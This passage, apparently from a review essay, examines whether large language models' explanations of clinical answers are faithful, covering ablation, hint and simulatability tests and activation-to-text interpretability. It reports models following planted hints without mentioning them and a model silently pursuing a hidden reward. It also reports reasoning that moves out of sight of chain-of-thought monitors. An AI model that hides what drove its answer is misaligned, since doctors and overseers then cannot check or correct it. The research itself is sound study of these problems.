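
Removing findings one at a time has a more basic problem, which none of these clinical studies works through: a completely faithful explanation can score 0. For example, a model might diagnose a disease whenever a patient has at least three of five findings. If a patient has all five, and the rationale correctly states the rule and lists them, removing any one finding leaves four. The diagnosis doesn't change, so the explanation scores 0. If another patient has exactly three of the findings, removing any one changes the diagnosis, so the same kind of explanation from the same model scores 1.

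The woman on the ward has two of the three qSOFA signs, the minimum for high risk. Removing either sign changes the result, so an explanation that names both signs gets a score of 1. If she also became confused, she would be in more danger, but removing any one of her three signs would no longer change the result, and the explanation's score would fall to 0. This kind of ablation score depends heavily on how close the patient is to the threshold.

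Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses interactions between steps, and they describe their results as a lower bound on how much the steps matter. Herrewijnen and colleagues object more generally that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. They add that an LLM may ignore the input and answer from stored knowledge. MedQA is public, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data even when a phrase is missing from the question. The cited findings would then not have driven the answer, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model handles a new patient.

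Removing a phrase may also leave its information elsewhere in the text. In one of Afolabi and colleagues' examples, a baby has "recurrent bacterial infections". They blacked out that phrase, but the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". Only the word "recurrent" was lost, and it is easy to infer from the repeated stays.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, provide evidence that exam answers often should stay the same after such edits. They changed details in medical questions, for example by altering the patient's age, negating a symptom or replacing "mild" with "severe". Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An unchanged answer was therefore rarely a sign that the model had ignored something important.

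For this reason, Xu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new detail. In 11 models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of edits changed neither the answer nor the relevant part of the reasoning. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B clearly misread the change and kept reasoning about the acute form. But a rationale may reasonably leave out an age that makes no difference, so the 72.9% is not a rate of unfaithfulness.

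The reasoning mentioned the edited detail after only 10.5% of edits. It may be more worrying that, by subtraction, about 17% of edits changed the answer without the reasoning mentioning the edited detail.

Xu and colleagues also repeated some of Lanham and colleagues' edits to the reasoning. Across 14 models, deleting, altering or reordering steps left accuracy almost unchanged, with a median difference of about zero. The models could still see the question and apparently did not need the written steps to answer it. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", as distinct from unfaithful, because it does not drive the answer but may still correctly describe what did. Most of the models were small, so the result may not hold for the strongest models on harder cases.

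### Answers that change anyway

An ablation score can also be too high. LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can also change an answer. Unless researchers measure these effects separately, they will count some accidental changes as evidence that a cited reason mattered.

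Bolla and colleagues measured both effects but did not subtract them from their score. They ran every question ten times and recorded how consistently each model answered. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question in three ways while keeping the clinical details. The comparison below is a reanalysis of their published figures, not one of their findings.

| Model | Answers that change on a plain rerun (at least) | Answers that change after rewording | Answers that change after removing a cited concept |
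|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 51% | 28% |

The first column is 1 minus the model's answer consistency. OpenBioLLM had a consistency of 0.73, so on average 73% of its runs gave its most common answer to a question. A second run would differ from the first 27% of the time if the first gave that answer, and more often if it gave a rarer one. Chance could therefore account for nearly all of OpenBioLLM's score of 0.28. This assumes that the ablation runs were as random as the ten repeated runs, which Bolla and colleagues do not state.

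For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording a question without removing anything changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. Their scores are therefore little evidence that the cited concepts mattered, though the comparison is strict because rewording alters the whole text and GPT-4o-mini may have lost some details when it did the rewording. The evidence is better for DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma and GPT-4o-mini, whose answers changed noticeably more often after a removal than after a rewording.

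Overlapping evidence lowers the score of a faithful explanation, and unstable answers raise the score of an unfaithful one, so the true share of cited concepts that influenced the answers could be well above or below 23.3%.

### The correctness paradox

Bolla and colleagues found that right answers had a lower Causal Faithfulness Score than wrong ones, 0.212 against 0.398, which they call the correctness paradox. They suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language. Their data also fit two more ordinary explanations.

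The first is overlapping evidence. In an easy case, several findings point to the same diagnosis, so a model is likely to be right and removing any one of them does not change its answer. In a borderline case, one finding may decide the answer, and the model is more likely to be wrong. This would produce the paradox even if every rationale were faithful.

The other is instability. Models probably give less consistent answers to questions they get wrong, and inconsistent answers change more often on any rerun. Bolla and colleagues report an average consistency of 0.88 across all answers, but do not report it separately for right and wrong ones. If it was 0.92 for right answers and 0.73 for wrong ones, which would fit that average, at least 8% of the right answers and 27% of the wrong ones would change by chance. That difference of 19 percentage points is as large as the paradox.

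Both explanations also predict two of the study's other findings, that the score rose with question difficulty and fell as answers became more consistent. Bolla and colleagues read the second finding as a warning that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut. That is possible, but a model with several good reasons for its answer would produce the same result.

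On the questions that MedGemma answered least consistently, removing a concept changed the answer 90% of the time, whereas a model that picked at random among five options would change its answer only 80% of the time. Some of the removals therefore probably had an effect beyond chance, although this group includes at most about 20 of the 150 questions. The paradox may have several causes, and the published results cannot show how much shortcuts contribute.

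Better ablation tests could separate these causes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a measure that compares the distribution of a model's answers before and after a change. If the model answers A in 73% of runs both with and without the lactate, the lactate has no measurable effect on how often the model gives that answer, even though a single run with it and a single run without it often disagree.

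When evidence overlaps, researchers can change all the cited reasons together. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for a system that matches patients to clinical trials. When the system rejects a patient, a second LLM edits the patient's chart just enough to resolve every stated reason for rejection. After the edits are checked, the system judges the patient again. If it still rejects the patient, it may have relied on something it did not state.

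A researcher could change the woman's breathing, blood pressure and lactate to normal values all at once. If the LLM still rated her as high risk, those three findings could not be the whole explanation, and the culture order would be a likely additional influence. If the rating fell, that would support the rationale without proving it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns that a changed answer does not by itself show that an explanation was faithful. The lactate, for example, might have affected the rating for a different reason from the one stated.

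### Hints that go unmentioned

Hint tests avoid some of these problems. If a model switches from the right answer to the specific wrong answer a hint suggests, the change is much less likely to be due to chance, and the researcher knows to look for the hint in the rationale.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to their 100 questions and asked the models for two to four sentences of reasoning. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT gave the suggested answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini.

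ChatGPT and Gemini never acknowledged a hint. Claude acknowledged 51 of the 100 wrong hints, but it followed those about as often as the ones it did not acknowledge. None of the models acknowledged a right hint, although right hints changed 9% to 14% of their answers. Afolabi and colleagues searched for acknowledgements using phrases such as "according to the hint", so they may have missed subtler ones.

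When a user tells a model which answer is right, adopting that answer is arguably just deference. Leaving the user's statement out of the rationale is more serious, because a doctor who read only the rationale would see medical arguments for a wrong answer and no sign that it came from the user.

Afolabi and colleagues also tried a version of Turpin and colleagues' position test, with three worked examples whose right answer was always B. This had little effect on the models, which chose B only 1% or 2% of the time when it was wrong, so there was hardly any influence for the explanations to leave out. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may resist this cue better, or that MedQA's reasoning may be comparatively simple. Other models remain sensitive to position. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 38.8 percentage points when Xu and colleagues shuffled the answer options.

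In a separate experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. On a scale from 1 to 5, the physicians gave a score of 4.0 to ChatGPT, 3.7 to Claude and 3.5 to Gemini for medical accuracy. They also judged ChatGPT's replies the most complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople saw much less difference between the models, and gave ChatGPT and Claude similar scores for trustworthiness (4.0 and 3.9). Agreement among the raters was only moderate in both groups.

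These ratings measure the quality of the replies, not their faithfulness. Physicians rated ChatGPT's replies highest, yet it never acknowledged a hint in the other experiment. The two experiments used different questions, but the contrast supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading.

How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave seven LLMs 1,804 medical questions with seven kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, a supposed guideline and the model's own earlier response. The average acknowledgement rate was below 10% for two kinds, the earlier response and clues in structured data. Rates also varied by model. QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, acknowledged up to 84% of hints, while GPT-4o acknowledged between 20% and 30%.

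These percentages need some caution because the formula that Ji and colleagues print does not seem to be the one they used. It divides the acknowledged switches by all hinted questions, including those where the model kept its answer. QwQ-32B would then have to switch its answer at least 84% of the time to reach 84%, which does not fit its above-average resistance to hints. They probably divided by the switched answers alone, as other researchers do.

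### What the reader gets to see

Companies often withhold a reasoning model's full chain of thought, or reasoning trace, so a doctor sees only the shorter response that follows. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared what the trace and the response reveal, using 8,627 questions and three models, including GPT-5.4, the newest model in any of these clinical tests.

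Researchers added a false sentence to each question that either gave invented clinical evidence for a wrong answer or asserted, without evidence, that the wrong answer was correct. GPT-5.4 chose that wrong answer 21% of the time with the invented evidence and 49% with the bare assertion. The two open models chose it more often, at 43% and 62% for gpt-oss-120b and 63% and 73% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

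The apparent source of the sentence also mattered. Assertions from an authority increased how often GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer by 71 percentage points, while those from a patient increased it by only 4. A false diagnosis in a senior doctor's note may therefore be much more dangerous than one that a patient suggests.

On a subset of 1,153 questions, between 81% and 98% of reasoning traces mentioned the planted sentence, compared with 7% to 90% of responses. The bare assertion had more influence, and fewer responses mentioned it. GPT-5.4 left it out of 87% of its responses, and 61% of those gave the planted answer, so just over half of all its responses to these questions gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning the sentence that suggested it.

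Models mentioned invented evidence more often than bare assertions, but in this study a response counted as mentioning the evidence even if it only repeated the claim, without identifying it as a late addition to the question. Repeating the claim still helps a doctor, because she can look for the finding in the record. She has nothing to look up if the response omits a bare assertion.

### Is silence unfaithful?

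Zaman and Srivastava apply their distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations to hint tests. A chain of thought that omits a hint may still have influenced the answer. To check this, they replaced reasoning that had failed a hint test with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one case 60%. The written steps had therefore influenced those answers, even though they did not mention the hint.

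Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model followed a planted sentence without mentioning it. They cut each trace off at various points, attached the first part to the original question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. The longer the part they attached, the more often the model gave the planted answer, so the planted sentence had influenced the reasoning even though the trace never mentioned it. The model gave the planted answer at least half the time after about a third of the trace when the planted sentence contained invented evidence, and after almost three quarters when it was a bare assertion.

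Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the chains are incomplete. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would mention it at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time. A doctor normally reads one rationale, so the rate for a single attempt is the one that matters.

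When a hint alone changed the model's answer and the rationale leaves the hint out, a doctor who reads the rationale would misjudge the recommendation in much the same way whether researchers call the text unfaithful or incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava are right, though, that the omission does not prove the rest of the reasoning irrelevant.

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training LLMs to reason more faithfully, describes a stricter hint test. The test uses only wrong hints and questions the model answers correctly without a hint. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by luck. The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

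A hospital could adapt this design to its own records without inventing any hints. It could take patients whose doctors had ordered blood cultures, delete the order from a copy of each record, and run the LLM perhaps 20 times on each version. For the patients whose usual rating changed, staff could count how many of the original rationales mentioned the order.

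## Whether rationales predict the model's behaviour and match its internal workings

Researchers use ablation and hint tests to look for rationales that fail. A rationale may still be useful if it helps people anticipate what the model will do with other patients. Simulatability is how well someone who reads an explanation can predict the model's answers on similar cases.

Suppose an LLM rates a woman as at high risk of sepsis and writes that her fast breathing was decisive. A doctor who believes this rationale will expect a lower rating for a man who has similar results but breathes normally. But if the LLM actually relied on the fact that a blood culture had been ordered for her, and one has been ordered for him too, it will probably also give him a high rating.

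### Predicting the answer for a similar patient

The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Three of their seven datasets are medical, covering heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. The others cover income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

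One heart disease case describes a man in his forties with chest pain, normal cholesterol and normal blood pressure. The tested LLM answers whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two of the listed features. They give another LLM, the predictor, both patients' descriptions and the answer about the first. The predictor predicts what the tested LLM will answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The tested LLM then answers the question about the second patient, which shows whether the predictions were right.

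Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors and calculated a Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

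Anyone who knows a model's rule can predict its answers, so a rationale that states the rule correctly should help a predictor. Measuring that improvement in prediction avoids a flaw in ablation tests, which can give a faithful rationale a score of 0 when several findings support the same answer.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that hint tests become uninformative as better models stop following hints. GPT-5.4's results in Linzmayer and Elhadad's study show that this has not yet happened in medicine.

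### What the explanations were worth

Explanations from all 18 LLMs helped the predictors, reducing their errors by 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a 35% reduction in errors. These figures are net of cases where an explanation turned a right prediction into a wrong one. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the smallest gain, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the largest. Beyond a modest level of ability, better LLMs did not reliably write more predictive explanations.

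The gain was largest for the diabetes dataset, at 43%, and smallest for the moral dilemmas, at 6%. Mayne and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from such differences, because the datasets vary in many ways. They also tested three prompt wordings with one LLM, Qwen3-32B, on the heart disease, breast cancer and income datasets combined. The prompts asked it to answer as a general assistant or as various kinds of expert, and the gain stayed between 26% and 30%.

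An explanation can make a model more predictable even when the model often gets the diagnosis wrong. Qwen3-32B had one of the highest overall gains in predictability, but it was right about only 52% of the heart disease cases, 61% of the diabetes cases and 32% of the breast cancer cases. The LLMs' stated confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Across all models, answers given with high confidence were right 57% of the time, and the few given with low confidence were right 68% of the time. But explanations were more predictive when the models stated high confidence.

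About 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. "Highly misleading" is a little too strong for the whole category, though, because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation.

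For breast cancer, the explanations were 1.8 times as likely to mislead every predictor when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. The degree of malignancy affected the LLMs' answers most, but misleading explanations were no more common when the patients differed in it. Radiotherapy may be harder to explain because it can suggest either a lower or a higher risk of recurrence. It reduces the risk, but doctors may also give it to patients whose risk is higher.

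Some of the remaining error comes from the LLMs rather than the explanations, because a model that answers the same question differently on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that knew each model's most common answers would reach a gain of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were 36% and 35%, so the explanations left out much of the models' predictable behaviour.

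The Qwen models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, predicted their answers better than their chains of thought, which averaged 722. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's hint test, by contrast, the full reasoning revealed planted sentences more often than the final response did. A short explanation may be better for conveying the criteria a model usually applies, while the full reasoning may be better for exposing an unusual influence.

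### What a high score can miss

Mayne and colleagues paired real cases because artificial edits can produce impossible ones. They show that an earlier method, which changes one feature at a time, created a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. But real patients' features tend to occur together, so a rationale that attributes an answer to the wrong feature can still predict the LLM's answers well. Rudin's simple stand-in models have the same weakness.

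The cases are also very short. The medical datasets have 8 to 13 features, all given in the prompt, and each question has two possible answers. A hospital record may contain hundreds of entries, including a senior doctor's opinion, and the answer may be any of thousands of diagnoses. Mayne and colleagues say that extending their measure to free text is an open problem, and that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst cases.

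All five predictors are LLMs, and their own biases affect the scores. Without an explanation, they predicted too often that the answer would change. For example, gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35% of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, and an explanation reduced this to 18%. Explanations removed about a third of the three weaker predictors' errors, but only about a quarter of the two stronger ones'. Some of the benefit could therefore come from any confident text that leads a predictor to predict that the model will keep its answer.

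### Do models know something an outsider does not?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible text would help as much as the model's own explanation. They replaced each explanation with one written by an LLM from a different family that had given the same answer.

The replacement explanations helped slightly less than a model's own. Averaged by model family, the gains were 30% to 36% with a model's own explanations and 28% to 33% with the replacements. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 percentage points for the Gemma models to 4.3 for the GPT-5 models. By dataset, it was 4.6 points for breast cancer, 4.0 for heart disease and 0.9 for the moral dilemmas.

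In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. The two LLMs disagreed about the paired employee, who had more education and had been with the company longer. All five predictors were right about the model's answer when they read its own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

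Mayne and colleagues conclude that LLMs have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. An LLM may get part of this advantage by rereading its hidden reasoning, but the Gemma models had a small advantage even though they don't produce hidden reasoning.

The same figures also show that little of the benefit depends on self-knowledge, since explanations from other models kept roughly nine tenths of it. This is close to what Wang's test would detect, because an outsider could have written a text that was almost as helpful. However, the comparison may understate self-knowledge. LLMs learn from similar text and may use similar criteria, so an accurate account of one model's answer could also be largely true of another model.

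### When people do the predicting

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tried a similar test on people. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no general-knowledge question with GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether all birds fly, and the second whether some birds do. The volunteers predicted the answer first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

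Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which is a gain of about 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. Confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

The volunteers did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. Explanations helped less when the new question changed a condition the explanation had not addressed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led volunteers away from a correct guess. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

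Hong and Roth also used LLMs as judges. Explanations raised the stronger judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30. Those figures may be inflated, because the judges could apparently decline to guess and may have guessed more often when given an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, the LLM judge made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time. LLM judges are therefore a poor substitute for human readers, and the gains Mayne and colleagues found may not carry over to doctors.

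The volunteers were not doctors, and a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. A doctor would know more about which findings should matter, but she might also find a fluent medical explanation more persuasive. If, like the volunteers, she gained more confidence than accuracy, she would be less likely to notice when the LLM was about to make a mistake.

It made little difference whether GPT-4 and the other LLMs wrote their explanations before or after answering. Those written afterwards helped the LLM judges slightly more, so a post hoc rationale is not necessarily a worse guide to a model's behaviour than a chain of thought.

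### Asking the model what would change its answer

A doctor could also ask the LLM, "What is the smallest change to this record that would make you rate the patient as low risk?" Researchers call the reply a counterfactual self-explanation. The doctor can easily check it by making the suggested change and running the LLM again in a new conversation.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran this check on ten open models with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged how pairs of sentences were related. They then edited each text to reverse their own answer. The success rate was 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size.

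In one condition, the models first identified the main reasons for their answer and then edited those parts of the text. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they reversed the answer less often. Asking for reasons first made the explanations look more human but describe the models less accurately. A hospital may get a similar result if it asks an LLM to structure its rationale the way a doctor would.

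In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked Llama-3.1-70B to revise a maths problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when it then solved it. On such problems, most models reached the target answer less than 10% of the time.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to do better, which would contradict Kalyvas and colleagues. But they also found that, on hypothetical decisions about individuals, the larger Llama succeeded 90% of the time and the smaller one 33%, and the larger Gemma also did much better than the smaller. The smaller version did slightly better only among the Mistral models. The two papers' findings on size probably conflict less than their summaries suggest.

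Success at this task is also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because some edits would change almost any model's answer. Someone who knew nothing about the model could suggest replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review. Similarly, an LLM that proposed making all the woman's vital signs normal would probably succeed even if it could not identify which of them had affected its answer. A better test would compare the model's edits with another model's, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations. Neither study used patients' records.

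### Looking inside the network

All these tests involve changing an LLM's input and observing its output. Researchers who have the model's parameters can also examine the steps in between. An LLM converts words into long lists of numbers called activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to the activity of neurons in a brain. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activations represent and how they lead to the output.

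Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced several computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. It asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found activity inside the model representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. The woman's symptoms and test results contributed to this activity, which contributed to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia activity, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis.

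In this case, the model had gone from findings to a suspected disease, then to a question about that disease. A rationale describing those steps would have been faithful, at least in outline.

The same model added 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimated the sum, while the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The answer was correct and the stated method was valid, but the model had not used that method.

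An LLM could describe a diagnosis in the same way, giving textbook steps that would lead to the right answer but that it did not use. The two cases come from one model that is now old, so they show that both things can happen, but not how often. The arithmetic case also helps explain why a model's own explanations are only slightly better than an outsider's. If the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, other models will describe it in the same way.

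### Turning activations into text

A more recent method turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the LLM they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which the researchers measure as:

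fraction explained = 1 − (average reconstruction error / total variation in the activations)

The fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions carried much of the information but not all of it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to a test much like a hint test. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the text back into activations and used the difference to adjust the model. It became much more likely to give an odd number. This is some evidence that the description identified a cause of the answer, although the model's behaviour on this prompt was sensitive to small changes.

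In another experiment, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. Claude's answer was right, but a clinical LLM could likewise replace a risk calculator's figure with its own estimate, and a doctor who read only its reply would not know.

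However, the descriptions are not reliable in detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contained false claims about the LLM's input text at "a substantial rate", which did not fall with further training. General themes were more accurate than specifics, so a description might correctly mention Korean historical records but name a source that was not in the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims only against the input text, so the error rate for claims about the LLM's reasoning is unknown.

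In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-standing aim of fully explaining neural networks to work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team has found a complete account difficult to achieve but is finding it practical to turn activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough as a main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

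Anthropic made this change partly out of concern that written reasoning will reveal less as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI similarly found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a newer model's chain of thought may show less of how it reached its diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is more accurate.

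### Would this satisfy the critics?

Text descriptions of a model's activations come closer than ordinary rationales to what Barez and colleagues ask for. Researchers can directly test whether the described content matters by editing a description, converting it back into activations and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The descriptions can also reveal an influence that never appears in the model's output. If an LLM had rated the woman on the ward as high risk because of the culture order, descriptions of its activations might repeatedly refer to a doctor's suspicion of infection.

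But describing what an activation represents does not by itself explain how the LLM reached its answer, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues. The LLM might represent the doctor's suspicion without using it in the rating. To find out, the researchers would have to alter the activation or remove the culture order from the record.

Rudin's argument against post hoc explanations still applies in full, because the description is an approximation written by another neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

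As with heatmaps, developers and auditors can tolerate these faults more easily than a doctor can, because they can compare descriptions across many patients and test the themes that recur. A doctor would also find it harder to check a false statement about the LLM's internal state than one about the lactate. Hospitals that use a commercial LLM over the internet usually cannot access its activations. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and versions of the tool for several open models, so a hospital that runs one of those models could examine it with the tool.

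## Right answers with wrong medical reasons

A rationale can correctly name what drove the answer and still be wrong about the patient or about medicine. It may describe a finding that is not in the scan or cite a guideline that recommends something else. Zohny's argument for giving doctors reasons they can contest depends on most of those reasons being true, or at least on doctors noticing the false ones.

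### Good answers, bad readings of the image

In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, on 207 questions from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They asked it to describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to choose one of five options. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties, then graded each part of GPT-4V's rationales against the journal's explanations.

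GPT-4V chose the right option 81.6% of the time and the physicians 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. (With books and the internet, the physicians reached 95.2%.) But GPT-4V gave a flawed rationale for 35.5% of its right answers. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognize that two skin lesions, seen from different angles, had the same cause. Some of the flaws were minor. When other doctors regraded 34 of the cases, they agreed only moderately about the image descriptions.

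Models did much worse with electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 928 tracings and asked how likely each was to show a heart attack. Both models were close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.52. An emergency physician and a cardiologist reviewed a sample of the explanations and judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 and 20 of Gemini's 37 completely incorrect.

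These samples are small, and the researchers deliberately chose them so that about half the answers were wrong, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary use. Some of the researchers are also affiliated with the company that makes a specialized program that outperformed both models. Still, GPT-4o's sample contained 20 right answers but only two fully correct explanations, so at least 18 of the right answers had partly or completely wrong explanations. For Gemini, the minimum is 8 of 20. Flawed explanations for right answers are common when models are mostly guessing.

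### Describing images that were never there

Researchers can check whether a description comes from an image by leaving the image out. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66% right with the images and 38% without them, while guessing would give 20%. Its score without images fell to 20% when the researchers replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones, so it had probably relied on familiar combinations of options. The researchers also reviewed responses by hand and found that the models had supported some right answers with invented visual findings. Without images, the older GPT-4o usually declined to answer, as a doctor would want, and so scored only 3%.

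In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about missing images. On average, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for medical diagnoses, the ones it invented were skewed towards serious disease, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

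They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than 10%. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a doctor reading them could not tell that the model had no image.

Newer models differ widely in how often they invent diagnoses. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked three of them 11,700 times to diagnose an image he had not attached, usually giving the patient's age, sex and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. Claude Opus 4.7 always declined for 30 of the 36 combinations of patient and image type, while GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment and told the models to fill in a form, which may have made invented diagnoses more common.

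For a 65-year-old white man asking about a "skin mole", Claude entered melanoma on the form in 94 of 100 responses. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", Claude declined every time. In 62 of the 94 melanoma responses, Claude noted in its written reasoning that the image was missing. A doctor who read the reasoning would have seen this warning, but it would have been lost if software copied only the diagnosis into the patient's record.

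Claude also suggested sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, for a young Black woman whose X-ray was missing, "based on demographics and classic pattern". The mention of demographics may well be faithful, since the diagnosis changed with the description of the patient, but demographics are a poor reason to believe that she has the disease.

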